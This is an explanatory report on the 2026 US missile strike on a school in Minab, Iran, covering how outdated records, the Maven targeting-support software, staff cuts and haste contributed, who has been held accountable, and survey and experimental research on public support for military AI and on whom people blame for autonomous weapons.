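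People approved the target and launched the missiles, and no autonomous weapon chose the school. The AI involved, the Maven Smart System, was a decision-support system that helped put the school on the target list.

### How the school became a target

Most of what the public knows about the targeting comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published in September as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry anonymously described its findings to Bloomberg. Satellite images support part of their account. The rest could be incomplete or slanted, and outsiders can't check it while the inquiry's report is secret.

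The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and US intelligence had classified the site as military years before the war. Commercial satellite images show walls and entrances separating the school from the base, apparently complete by 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The images are the strongest evidence in this account because they don't depend on anonymous officials.

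Bloomberg's sources say at least one American analyst detected changes at the site as early as 2019, but logged them in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting. That database still listed the school as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. Truthout's opinion piece *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (2026) cites a CNN report that US commanders bypassed warnings about outdated targeting data. The CNN report is more damaging because it would mean the commanders knew there was a problem and went ahead, whereas they may have known nothing about an unread note in the wrong system.

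In the last days of February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault. Planners at US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the Guard's naval division was high on their list. Somebody entered the school into Maven along with the other candidates, still under its old label, and Maven listed it as a recommended target for the first day. The officials told Bloomberg that such lists had taken staff hours to prepare in past conflicts, and that Maven did much of that work in several minutes.

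Imagery specialists, lawyers and operational commanders then normally review the target. According to the same officials, no member of a civilian harm mitigation team reviewed the Minab site. These teams map where civilians live and work, estimate how many are present, and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. Their review wasn't mandatory, but it had become routine. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the teams by roughly 90%, and Centcom's went from ten people to one. Talking Points Memo says Centcom later refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign. Officials also said that someone had decided to leave the team out of planning, so staff shortages don't fully explain the missing review.

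On the morning of February 28, a Saturday and a school day in Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) notes that the United States is the only country in the conflict that uses Tomahawks. There is little doubt that the United States fired the missiles, even without an official admission.

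The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which reported in September, gives a different account of why the US attacked the building. It says the US relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was there, according to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The officials cited by Bloomberg describe an old naval facility on a prepared list. Both could be true if planners expected to find the commander at what they took to be his headquarters. But if somebody had recent information about who was in the building, it is harder to understand how they missed a school with about 400 pupils, and the officials' account of an old record would omit something important.

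### How many people died

The best-supported death tolls are 156 and 157. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156 in April: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, one teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a school bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. ABC Color's breakdown also adds up to 156, but with 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and one clinic worker. *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (YAC News, 2026) gives the UN mission's figure as at least 156. Airwars (2026), a British group that records civilian deaths, identified victims by name and reconstructed their family trees. It counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded.

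Iranian officials generally give a higher toll of 168, and Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* gives an early toll of 175. Bloomberg says only that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children, some of whom may not have been pupils. By that count, the strike was the deadliest American targeting error for children this century.

The early reports were also wrong about who the victims were. UN experts first spoke of at least 165 dead schoolgirls, according to Tehran Times' *UN special rapporteur describes Minab school attack as war crime*. Much of the press still calls it a girls' school, but the prosecutor counted 73 boys among the 120 pupils. That is a good reason to prefer the later, itemised counts.

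### What caused the mistake

Four explanations have been offered for the failure: outdated data, overreliance on AI, cuts to civilian-protection staff, and the speed the administration ordered. They mostly explain different parts of the failure, though they are often presented as competing explanations.

The school was proposed as a target because its record was outdated. People made that record and left it uncorrected for most of a decade, including the years after 2021 when the Pentagon was building up its work on civilian harm. Maven, the staff cuts and the order for a rapid assault can't have caused the original error. If the database had been right, the school probably would not have been harmed, even with the same haste and software.

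The other three explain why nobody caught the error. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 proposed targets rest on outdated records, and each target goes through three independent checks, each of which catches half of the errors that reach it. On average, 10 × 0.5³ = 1.25 bad targets get through. If one check is cut to save staff, and haste reduces the other two to catching a quarter of errors each, the average rises to 10 × 0.75², or about 5.6. If reviewers also skip one of the remaining checks because they think the software does it, the average rises to 7.5. The example shows how all four explanations could be true together. In it, fixing any one of the problems would save lives, and fixing the records would save the most.

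Checks also provide less assurance than they seem to if they all depend on the same source. An imagery specialist looking at a recent photograph may see a football pitch, but a lawyer reading the database entry will see a Guard facility, and so will the commander who reads the lawyer's summary. Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data, so a target may look well corroborated even when its military status depends on one old entry.

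Nothing in the officials' account supports the claim that Maven mistook a school for a base, since the software was working from a label that people had supplied. That claim tends to get mixed up with what the officials told Bloomberg, which is that some Centcom personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence and so relied on it too much. This would be a case of automation bias. It's plausible, but the officials are anonymous, and people inside the military may have reasons to blame software or politics rather than their colleagues' checks.

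A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data that goes into Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed the software had caused the strike. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts partly supported the company's position, telling Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for data quality. They added that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the contract.

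Palantir's defence answers the charge that Maven malfunctioned, but it doesn't explain why trained staff thought Maven would check the intelligence for them. Palantir employs several former senior officers, some with high-level clearances at Centcom's headquarters in Tampa, to keep the software running. If employees or training materials had encouraged the staff's belief, Palantir would share the blame, whatever the contract said. If Centcom's people assumed it on their own, the fault lies with whoever trained them. Bloomberg could not establish where the belief came from.

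After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the feature had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that the check was technically possible in February, but it doesn't show that Palantir had a duty to provide it. American courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, partly because doing so would discourage repairs.

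How much the staff cuts mattered is also uncertain. Bloomberg found it unclear whether a civilian-harm review would have been enough to raise questions about the site, though mapping nearby civilians might turn up a school with its own entrance. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards". He had been forced out of the civilian-harm programme the year before, so he isn't a neutral witness on the cuts. But his criticism extends beyond them, because confirming what a building is is part of ordinary targeting and should happen whether or not a specialist team exists.

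The ordered tempo is the hardest factor to judge from outside. The officials say it cut the time for finalising targets, which is plausible given that forces hit more than 1,000 in 24 hours. But staff can review a fixed site before a war starts, and this one had been in the files for years. Haste may explain why nobody made a final check in February 2026, but staff had already had seven years to act on the changes an analyst had spotted.

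### What each of them has had to explain

The analysts and targeting staff have probably answered the most questions, all in private. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays CNN's reporting. The Pentagon has announced no discipline. The analyst who noted the changes in 2019 seems to deserve less blame than most, although investigators should ask whether anyone had told analysts how to get a correction into the main database.

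The officers and lawyers who approved the target have not been named. If they honestly believed the label, a war crimes prosecution would be difficult. Military law could still punish them if they neglected a duty to look at a recent image, but nobody outside the inquiry knows what their instructions were.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, has had to give a limited public account of the strike. In May he told the House of Representatives that the damage at the school was linked to an American attack nearby. He also said he was committed to transparency. But his command has considerable control over what is made public. Cooper ordered the investigation, which then passed to a general from outside Centcom. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress say this general submitted a first version in April and Centcom has held it since.

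Centcom may also have obstructed a separate review. Sputnik's *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026) relays a CNN report on the assessment that normally follows a strike. The first two phases ended within a week and confirmed that the US was responsible. The third, usually done by the Defense Intelligence Agency, would have examined why the strike happened, but the Pentagon reportedly never authorised it. One of CNN's sources said Centcom had "locked down the investigation". Sputnik is Russian state media, but its account fits complaints from American lawmakers.

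Political leaders have answered few of the many questions they have faced about the strike. On March 7 President Donald Trump told reporters that the attack "was done by Iran", and later that week he suggested that another country might have fired the missile. In June he said the investigation showed that nobody had attacked the school on purpose. In July he said he doubted anybody would ever be able to say what happened, although some Pentagon personnel had reportedly known within hours that the missiles were American. Hegseth said in March that the Pentagon was investigating.

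Members of Congress have pressed Hegseth repeatedly. Truthout describes a March 11 letter in which more than 40 senators asked, among other things, what the intended target was and whether anyone had used AI to select it. More than 150 House members wrote the next day. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that other lawmakers demanded the probe's findings in July. In September, Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth. One of its articles linked the strike to Hegseth's dismantling of civilian-protection staff and his removal of senior military lawyers. Hegseth was still in office in mid-October.

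By then his advisers had told Pentagon staff that the report would stay secret at least until after the midterm elections, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. Elections are one of the few ways political leaders can face consequences for a mistaken strike, but voters went to the polls on November 3 without the findings. EFE reported on November 27 that the Pentagon still hadn't released them.

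The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon could put off that deadline indefinitely by keeping the investigation open. Officials told Bloomberg that the inquiry had been all but complete for months, while the Pentagon said in October that it was still under way. A fixed date, or an obligation to hand over whatever draft exists, would be harder to avoid. The provision also would not require the Pentagon to give the report to the public or the families. The Senate's draft seeks to compel the release of Minab and other civilian-harm investigations, and negotiators were still working on a joint text in October.

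Palantir's only public explanation so far is its statement to Bloomberg. The government is Palantir's customer and holds most of the evidence, and it would have to reveal its own failures to blame the company. Neither therefore has much reason to publish a detailed account of what Centcom's staff expected from Maven.

The strongest official finding against the United States as a state comes from the UN mission, which found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission concluded that the missiles that hit the school were aimed at that building, not at the base next door, but it did not conclude that the US knew the building was a school. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission as finding that the US had acted "with the requisite mental element of recklessness". Accounts saying the mission found that the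 US intentionally targeted a school can therefore be misread.

Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, and the mission's conclusion is open to question on that point. In Bloomberg's account, the analyst knew about the changes at the site, while the people who approved the strike trusted the record. One government office may have a warning that no decision-maker knows about. If CNN is right that commanders bypassed warnings, the finding of recklessness is much stronger. "Reasonable grounds" is also a lower standard than a criminal court would apply.

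Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) made a more modest claim in March, that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The public evidence seems to support this well, since checking a recent image of a fixed site would have been practicable and the claim doesn't depend on what anyone was thinking.

The UN report isn't binding. A White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council, which received it, had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes. Victims' relatives are suing the United States for compensation in a Tehran court, which held the first hearing on November 24. An Iranian vice president, Majid Ansari, says Iran has also submitted evidence to courts in the US and four European countries and is considering the ICC, according to Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly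 Minab School Strike* (2026). Only Iranian officials have described those foreign cases, and state immunity would be a serious obstacle to them. The Iranian court might issue a formal finding, but Washington would be unlikely to pay.

The Pentagon has been more forthcoming about its own dead. On March 1 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. According to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, the Army completed a report of nearly 400 pages, and a general briefed at least three of the families in mid-November. One briefing lasted about three hours. The Army hasn't published the report, and relatives were still frustrated by what they saw as a lack of accountability, but they were able to question a general. EFE met a father in the ruins of the Minab school who wanted to ask how a country with the best satellites and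 missiles had come to attack it.

### Kunduz and Kabul

American forces had made comparable mistakes before they had Maven. In 2015 they attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Three days later, the American commander in the country told the Senate that his forces had hit it by mistake, and President Barack Obama apologised to MSF the next day. The military published a redacted report almost seven months after the attack, made small payments to victims' families and set aside money for rebuilding. MSF wanted an independent international inquiry but did not get one.

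A drone crew followed a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours on August 29, 2021. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members at the airport, and analysts were looking for the next attack. They mistook the driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, for a militant and water containers for explosives. The missile killed ten civilians, including seven children. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the strike "righteous". After a *New York Times* investigation, the head of Centcom, General Kenneth McKenzie, admitted the mistake and said he was fully responsible. An Air Force review blamed confirmation bias and poor communication but found no violation of the law. The Pentagon punished nobody, and McKenzie stayed in his post until he retired the next spring.

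| | Kunduz, 2015 | Kabul, 2021 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 42 | 10 | About 156 |
| Mistake | Crew took a hospital for a building held by the Taliban | Analysts took an aid worker for a bomber | Database still listed a school as a military site |
| Official admission | After 3 days | After 19 days | None after nearly 9 months |
| Findings | Redacted report after almost 7 months | Summary after about 2 months | Unpublished |
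| Discipline | 16 administrative measures, no trials | None | None announced |
| Money for victims | Payments to families | Payments and relocation offered | None announced |

These cases make it hard to blame AI for the lack of punishment. After Kunduz and Kabul, investigators knew who had looked at what and who had given the order, but nobody stood trial. Armed forces were already lenient towards people who killed civilians by mistake. If the Pentagon published the Minab report, these precedents suggest it would lead to reprimands at most.

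AI doesn't explain the silence either. The decision to withhold the findings on Minab looks political. By the officials' account, the Pentagon traced the error to a particular database entry and knew about the analyst's note, so it seems to understand this strike about as well as it understood the one in Kabul. Washington may not want to give Iran a propaganda victory during a war, but in 1988, while American and Iranian forces were also fighting, the Pentagon acknowledged on the same day that the *Vincennes* had shot down Flight 655. Outside pressure was also stronger in the earlier cases, since MSF had its own staff in the hospital and American journalists could visit the street in Kabul.

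Maven may have changed the kind of mistake people make. The crew in Kunduz and the analysts in Kabul looked at their targets and misjudged them, and an investigator could ask them what they had seen and why they believed it. In Minab, possibly nobody assessed the building during the final preparations, because each person assumed that an earlier analyst, a later reviewer or the software had done so. Bureaucracies could fail in this way before AI, and the officers who approved the Kunduz strike without checking their list came close to it. But software that cuts list-making from hours to minutes removes many chances for a staff officer to open a photograph and notice a football pitch.

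## What do people expect of these weapons, and whom do they blame?

Most people in recent surveys accept military AI that gathers information or proposes targets, but are less comfortable with weapons that attack without human intervention. Many change their minds when they hear that such a weapon makes fewer mistakes than a human pilot. In experiments where a machine kills civilians, participants generally still blame the officers who sent it. Studies disagree about whether its operator gets less blame.

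### Six uses of AI in nine countries

The broadest recent evidence is an Ipsos survey of 9,000 adult internet users, 1,000 in each of nine countries, analysed in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). The survey ran from January 28 to March 2, 2026. The war with Iran began on February 28, so nearly all of the survey period fell before the strike on the school in Minab.

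Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"), with 4 as neutral. Three don't directly involve killing: searching satellite images for enemy supply routes, recommending safe evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. Two are decision-support systems: one identifies potential targets for air strikes, and the other suggests ways to attack during combat. The last is an autonomous weapon, a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". Respondents also said how far they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

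| Country | Finding supply routes | Identifying air-strike targets | Autonomous defence system | Machines should never decide on life and death alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
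| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |

The autonomous weapon, which attacks by itself, had the lowest average rating in every country. Its average was below the neutral score of 4 only in the UK, where it was 3.89, and sampling error could explain that difference. It scored lower than software that suggests attacks, by between 0.2 points (in Taiwan) and 0.65 points (in Germany).

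Taiwan and Finland are both near a threatening power, yet the Taiwanese gave the autonomous weapon its highest rating and the Finns gave it one of the lowest, so living near such a power doesn't explain the ranking. The high Chinese ratings may partly reflect reluctance to criticise the armed forces in a survey. Jungherr and colleagues also found signs that people in different countries use the scale somewhat differently, so small gaps between countries mean little.

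Americans gave an average rating of 4.85 to AI that identifies targets for air strikes, which is roughly what the Maven Smart System does. But respondents weren't told who would check the targets or for how long, so some may have imagined a careful review and others an officer clicking through a list. The survey therefore can't show whether people would accept the way American forces used Maven in Iran.

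About 12% of respondents rated none of the six uses, mostly because they chose "cannot assess". These people were more likely to be older, female or less educated, and to object on principle to machines that kill. The averages in the table therefore leave out some of the people most likely to disapprove. "Cannot assess" was much more common in France (28.5%) than in China (6.6%).

The last two columns of the table are hard to reconcile. Americans agreed strongly (6.05) that machines should never decide on life and death without human control, but they rated a weapon that seems to do that slightly above neutral. The wording may explain part of this, since a "defence system" that destroys "enemy units" could suggest a ship's gun shooting down missiles, or a battle with no civilians nearby. Jungherr and colleagues think an offensive weapon would have met more resistance. People may also hold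 a general principle and make exceptions to it.

### What predicts support

The best predictor of support for military AI was a belief that AI is good for society in general. Jungherr and colleagues measured this belief on a seven-point scale, using questions about economic growth, government planning, communication with voters and threats to humanity. People who scored one point higher rated the six military uses 0.45 points higher on average, after the researchers adjusted for the other things they measured. People who were one point more willing to accept military force rated those uses 0.17 points higher.

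Principled objection to autonomous killing had almost no relationship with the average rating of all six uses, which is unsurprising because five of them don't involve autonomous killing. It did predict lower support for the autonomous weapon, but seeing AI as beneficial was a stronger predictor even there. With all predictors on a common scale, the coefficient was −0.17 for principled objection and +0.74 for seeing AI as beneficial.

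A person's nationality is a poor predictor of their answers, because only about 5% of the variation in support was between countries. The rest was between people in the same country.

People who saw AI as more dangerous were slightly more supportive of its military use, which the researchers hadn't expected. They suggest that some respondents want their own country to have a dangerous technology if its enemies will have it too, or that people who think AI is powerful expect both benefits and harm from it. A simpler possibility is that some people pick high numbers whatever the question. That would also help explain why people with more confidence in international rules were more supportive, when the researchers had predicted the opposite. A survey taken at one point in time can't show which explanation is right, or that opinions about AI cause opinions about weapons.

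### The dispute over what polls measure

Earlier polls seemed to show firmer opposition. In a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, about 55% opposed autonomous weapons. A 2018 Ipsos poll in 26 countries found 61% opposed and 22% in favour. Those polls asked whether people supported or opposed such weapons, while the 2026 survey asked how appropriate a particular defensive system was, so the difference in results does not show that the public has changed its mind.

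Campaigners for a ban have used these polls in a legal argument. The Martens clause, found in several treaties on the law of war, appeals to "the dictates of public conscience". Campaigners say that if most people find autonomous weapons abhorrent, using them would violate that clause.

In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz challenged surveys that asked about autonomous weapons without context, because he thought they revealed little about what people would accept in a war. In two experiments with Americans, he varied the circumstances described. Support for developing the weapons rose when other countries or armed groups were developing them, and support for using them rose when this would protect American troops or when they worked better than the alternatives.

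Carpenter objected that Horowitz's scenarios favoured the weapons. Experts still argue about whether autonomous weapons will protect soldiers, but a scenario can present this as fact. Readers then can't answer that the weapon probably won't protect soldiers, although that may be their whole reason for opposing it.

Both criticisms seem right. A poll without context measures people's reaction to an idea, perhaps coloured by films, and Horowitz showed that this reaction can change. His experiments measure what people would think if certain claims were true, so they don't show a government whether the public would accept a weapon that falls short of those claims. People's reasons for objecting matter for the Martens clause. Those who stop objecting when the weapon becomes more accurate are asking for better weapons, while an objection that remains comes closer to what campaigners mean by public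 conscience.

### How much does accuracy matter?

*Algorithmic Aversion?* describes an experiment that tried to separate these objections. In June 2022, 999 Americans read about a UN-backed force fighting the militant group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The force had found a suspected training camp in a village. Its commander could send either a drone whose human pilot would choose the targets or an autonomous drone that would choose its own. Everyone read that either drone might mistake civilians for insurgents. Participants then said which drone the commander should use.

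The researchers randomly divided participants into five groups of about 200. One group received no further information, and only 7% of its members chose the autonomous drone. Another read that the two drones had been equally likely to misidentify civilians in earlier operations. Two more groups read that the piloted drone was riskier, by a small margin in one group and a large margin in the other. The last group read that the risks were equal and that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths.

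The published results are odds ratios. The odds of choosing the autonomous drone are the share of people who chose it divided by the share who didn't. A 7% share gives odds of 0.07 ÷ 0.93, or about 0.075. Hearing that the risks were equal doubled the odds to about 0.15, which corresponds to 13% of people. Hearing that the autonomous drone was slightly safer multiplied the odds by another 10.24, to about 1.55, which corresponds to roughly 60%. A larger safety advantage raised the share only to about two-thirds, an increase that could be due to chance.

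When the two drones were equally accurate, nearly nine in ten people wanted a human pilot. A majority preferred the autonomous drone once it was slightly more accurate, but about a third still wanted a human pilot when the autonomous drone was much safer. Accuracy can't be their only concern, unless they didn't believe the figures.

The experiment is also biased toward the weapon in the way Carpenter complained about, because no group read that the autonomous drone was *more* likely to hit civilians. Such a group might have added little, since preference for the drone could hardly have fallen far below 7%. A better test would tell people that the evidence on accuracy was disputed, which is closer to what a voter would hear.

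The reasons people give depend on how researchers ask. Among participants who were told nothing about risk and chose the piloted drone, most gave reasons to do with mistakes, such as that a human would be better at recognising civilians. In a 2020 Ipsos poll that the study cites, 66% of opponents of autonomous weapons agreed that letting machines kill would "cross a moral line", while 42% were worried about technical failures. A list of reasons may remind people of moral objections they wouldn't have thought to mention, or help them express a discomfort they find hard to put into words.

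A month later, the researchers questioned 836 of the participants again to look for moral objections more directly. The questions included whether only humans should be allowed to kill other humans, and whether a machine that decided on executions in prisons would violate the prisoners' dignity. The researchers found only limited evidence that people who cared more about dignity were more opposed to the autonomous drone.

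Telling people that officers would be held accountable made no detectable difference to their choice. Accountability may still matter to them. Some participants may have doubted the promise, since armed forces have seldom punished anyone for such mistakes, and with about 200 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilians killed by an autonomous drone than by a piloted one, and 55% said the same about moral responsibility. But those who thought so were no less likely to choose the autonomous drone.

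An experiment published in 2026 tested whether these results hold outside the United States. Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Anja Dahlmann ran it in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, and Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises it. Information about the risk of misidentifying targets affected people similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, which answers the suspicion that earlier experiments had inflated support by using terrorists as targets. Support was highest in China. In the Ipsos survey, Chinese respondents had also rated the autonomous weapon higher than Americans and Germans did. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka had also run the American experiment, so confirmation from an unconnected team would be stronger.

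### Who gets the blame?

In *Political Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (2015), the political scientist James Igoe Walsh studied whom people blame after an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, which is a different question from whether they support the weapon before anyone uses it. He expected people to respond to the new technology by holding more people responsible, without excusing anyone, and his survey experiment supported this. Participants still held political and military leaders responsible when autonomous weapons were involved, but they also attributed responsibility to the weapons' designers and programmers.

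Other researchers have asked whether people blame the machine itself. Dawtry and Callan (2024), in *Hazardous machinery*, gave 145 people short descriptions of accidents in settings such as factories and hospitals. The descriptions were identical except that some called the device an "autonomous robot" and others a "machine". Participants blamed the robot 0.29 points more than the machine on a seven-point scale, but blamed the safety manager equally in both cases. A repeat with 143 people found a similar difference of 0.35 points. In both studies, people also thought the robot was more able to control itself and influence events, which seemed to explain part of the extra blame.

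Their next experiment had a military setting. It gave 282 people a description of an armed humanoid robot, which had either basic sensors and closer human oversight or advanced sensors and more independence. In the story, a commanding officer ordered a technical operator to send the robot into a compound to capture or kill a terrorist. The robot fired its machine gun in circumstances that the story left unclear, and a girl later died of her wounds. Participants rated the blame that each party deserved for what happened to her:

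- The robot's average rose from 2.95 for the basic version to 3.53 for the advanced one. This is a difference of about a third of a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call small to medium.
- The officer's average was 5.03 with the basic robot and 5.02 with the advanced one.
- The operator's average fell from 4.90 to 4.73, which could easily be chance.

Participants therefore blamed the robot somewhat more without blaming the officer any less. They could do this because they rated each party separately, so the scores didn't have to add up to a fixed total. They blamed even the advanced robot much less than either human.

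*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) found, by contrast, that participants blamed drone operators less for a mistake that killed civilians when the machine was more autonomous. Its three experiments, run with a representative sample of Americans, varied how much of the work a human and a machine did.

The two results on operators partly conflict. One reason may be that the operators did different jobs. A pilot who picks out a bus and attacks it has made the mistake himself, whereas an operator whose drone picks out the bus has only launched the drone, so it makes sense to blame the operator less. Dawtry and Callan's operator deployed an armed robot on an officer's orders in both versions, so his part in the attack changed less. Their sample was also small, and their results are compatible with anything from a slight increase in the operator's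 blame to a fall of about half a point, so they may have missed a real decline.

In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) tested cases in which a human and a machine act independently and both contribute to the harm. Their three studies had 628 participants in total and used scenarios from driving, medicine and the military. Participants blamed whichever party had broken a rule or standard, and they blamed machines about as much as humans. In the last study, the more blame one party received, the less the other received, regardless of which was the machine.

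That finding is closer to Zwald and colleagues' than to Dawtry and Callan's. It suggests that people blame a human less if they can see that the machine made a mistake and the human didn't. In Dawtry and Callan's story, nobody knew why the robot had fired, so participants had little reason to excuse the officer. The difference may also come from the wording of the studies' questions. A single experiment that varied both the operator's job and the reason for the mistake would help decide between these explanations.

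Research on self-driving cars gives some support to Walsh's finding about designers. Dawtry and Callan cite studies in which people blamed the person in a self-driving car less than an ordinary driver, and blamed the manufacturer more. However, a car's maker is easy to identify. Few people could say who wrote the targeting software in a military drone, and a government may classify that information.

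These experiments give little support to the idea that autonomy makes people stop blaming leaders. The evidence that autonomy shifts blame away from operators is mixed. If Zwald and colleagues are right, ordinary people may be fairer to operators than Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone suggests, at least when they know how little the operator controlled.

Participants in experiments are told who gave the order, what the machine could do and how many people died, but this information is hard to get outside an experiment. After Minab, Americans didn't know the names of the officers who had approved the target, and their president at first blamed Iran. People may be willing to hold commanders responsible without knowing which ones to blame. The experiments also deal mainly with machines that attack or cause accidents themselves, so they provide less evidence about decision-support systems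 like Maven.

### Does the promise of precision make people less forgiving?

Governments often defend new weapons as precise. In *Precision Weapons, Civilian Casualties, and Support for the Use of Force* (2015), Walsh argued that this can backfire. People who expect a weapon to spare civilians may treat civilian deaths as failures when they would once have accepted them as a regrettable part of war. His survey experiments broadly supported the argument.

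Precision can also make it easier to start using force. In a series of experiments published in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), Walsh and Marcus Schulzke found Americans more willing to support military action by drones than by ground troops. This fits the results of *Algorithmic Aversion?*, where a small advantage in accuracy greatly increased support for the autonomous drone. The promise of precision may therefore increase support before a strike but reduce it after one goes wrong. An experiment would have to follow the same people through both stages to show whether those persuaded by the promise were also the angriest afterwards.

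An honest promise of greater accuracy can still lead to disappointment. Suppose, using invented figures, that piloted drones hit civilians by mistake in 8% of strikes and autonomous drones in 5%. Over 400 strikes, the expected number of mistakes falls from 32 to 20. The public will see reports of the 20 mistakes, with photographs and names, but not of the 12 that were avoided. And if autonomous drones are so cheap and fast that the military carries out 1,000 strikes instead of 400, the expected number of mistakes rises to 50, although the claim about accuracy was true. Experiments that ask people to choose a weapon for a single strike can't capture this effect, because they leave out how a new weapon might change the number of strikes.

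The word "precise" can also mislead people about which part of an attack works well. Someone who hears that a weapon is precise may reasonably think it hits the right people, when the manufacturer means only that it hits where it is aimed. The missiles in Minab seem to have hit the building they were aimed at, and better guidance would not have corrected the outdated record. Survey questions about "precision weapons" that don't distinguish between the two meanings can't show which one respondents had in mind.

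There is also some evidence that people are particularly hard on machines that make mistakes. Psychologists have found that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human when the two make the same error. Meier and colleagues, however, found that people blamed humans and machines about equally for breaking the same rule. These findings could both be true, because people can doubt that a machine will do better next time without blaming it more for what it did. If the public loses confidence in a weapon, a government may have to stop using it even if nobody thinks the weapon was to blame.

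### What do people think the weapons can do?

Few studies measure how well people think autonomous weapons perform, as opposed to whether they support them. Someone can oppose a weapon they consider highly accurate because they believe a machine shouldn't decide to kill, or support one they think makes many mistakes because the enemy has one. The Ipsos survey of nine countries included questions about whether AI would help the economy or help governments manage crises, but not about how often a military system would hit the wrong target.

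A smaller survey for *Algorithmic Aversion?* is one of the few direct measures of what people expect. In it, 300 Americans read the Nigerian scenario without any figures and estimated the risk that each drone would misidentify its target. The average estimate was about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. People who thought the autonomous drone was safer were more likely to choose it, but those who thought the risks were equal still tended to prefer the human pilot.

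These estimates are high. If respondents meant them literally, they expected the autonomous drone to be wrong more often than right, and a human pilot to be wrong more than a third of the time. But many may have used the percentages loosely, to express that a mistake was quite likely. The researchers cite figures suggesting that about one in eight people killed in American drone strikes was a civilian, but that is a share of deaths and can't be compared directly with the chance of misidentifying a target. The 18-point gap between the two drones is probably more informative than either number. It also helps to explain why, in the main experiment, just telling people that the risks were equal doubled the odds that they would choose the autonomous drone.

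Zwald and colleagues also asked about trust in the systems' reliability, and found that it made little difference whether a human or a machine was in control. This result and the 18-point gap don't necessarily conflict, because the questions were different. A person could trust a drone to fly and fire as it should, and still doubt that it can distinguish a farmer from an insurgent. Participants in the same experiments also had less *interpersonal* trust in the operator as the machine became more autonomous, so different kinds of trust don't all change together.

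A useful survey on decision-support systems would ask what people think the human does. It could describe an officer approving targets from a list and ask how long the officer spends on each one, what evidence is on the screen, and how many wrong targets out of 100 the officer would catch. People who approve of AI that identifies targets may be assuming a level of checking that the officer has no time for. If so, their approval depends as much on what they believe about the officer as on what they believe about the software.

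Researchers could ask these questions fairly inexpensively, but they would have trouble judging how accurate the answers were. They would need to know how often the systems misidentify targets in conditions like those in the scenario, and armed forces seldom publish such figures. Without them, nobody outside the military can tell whether a guess of 55% is far too pessimistic or, for some weapons in some places, about right.

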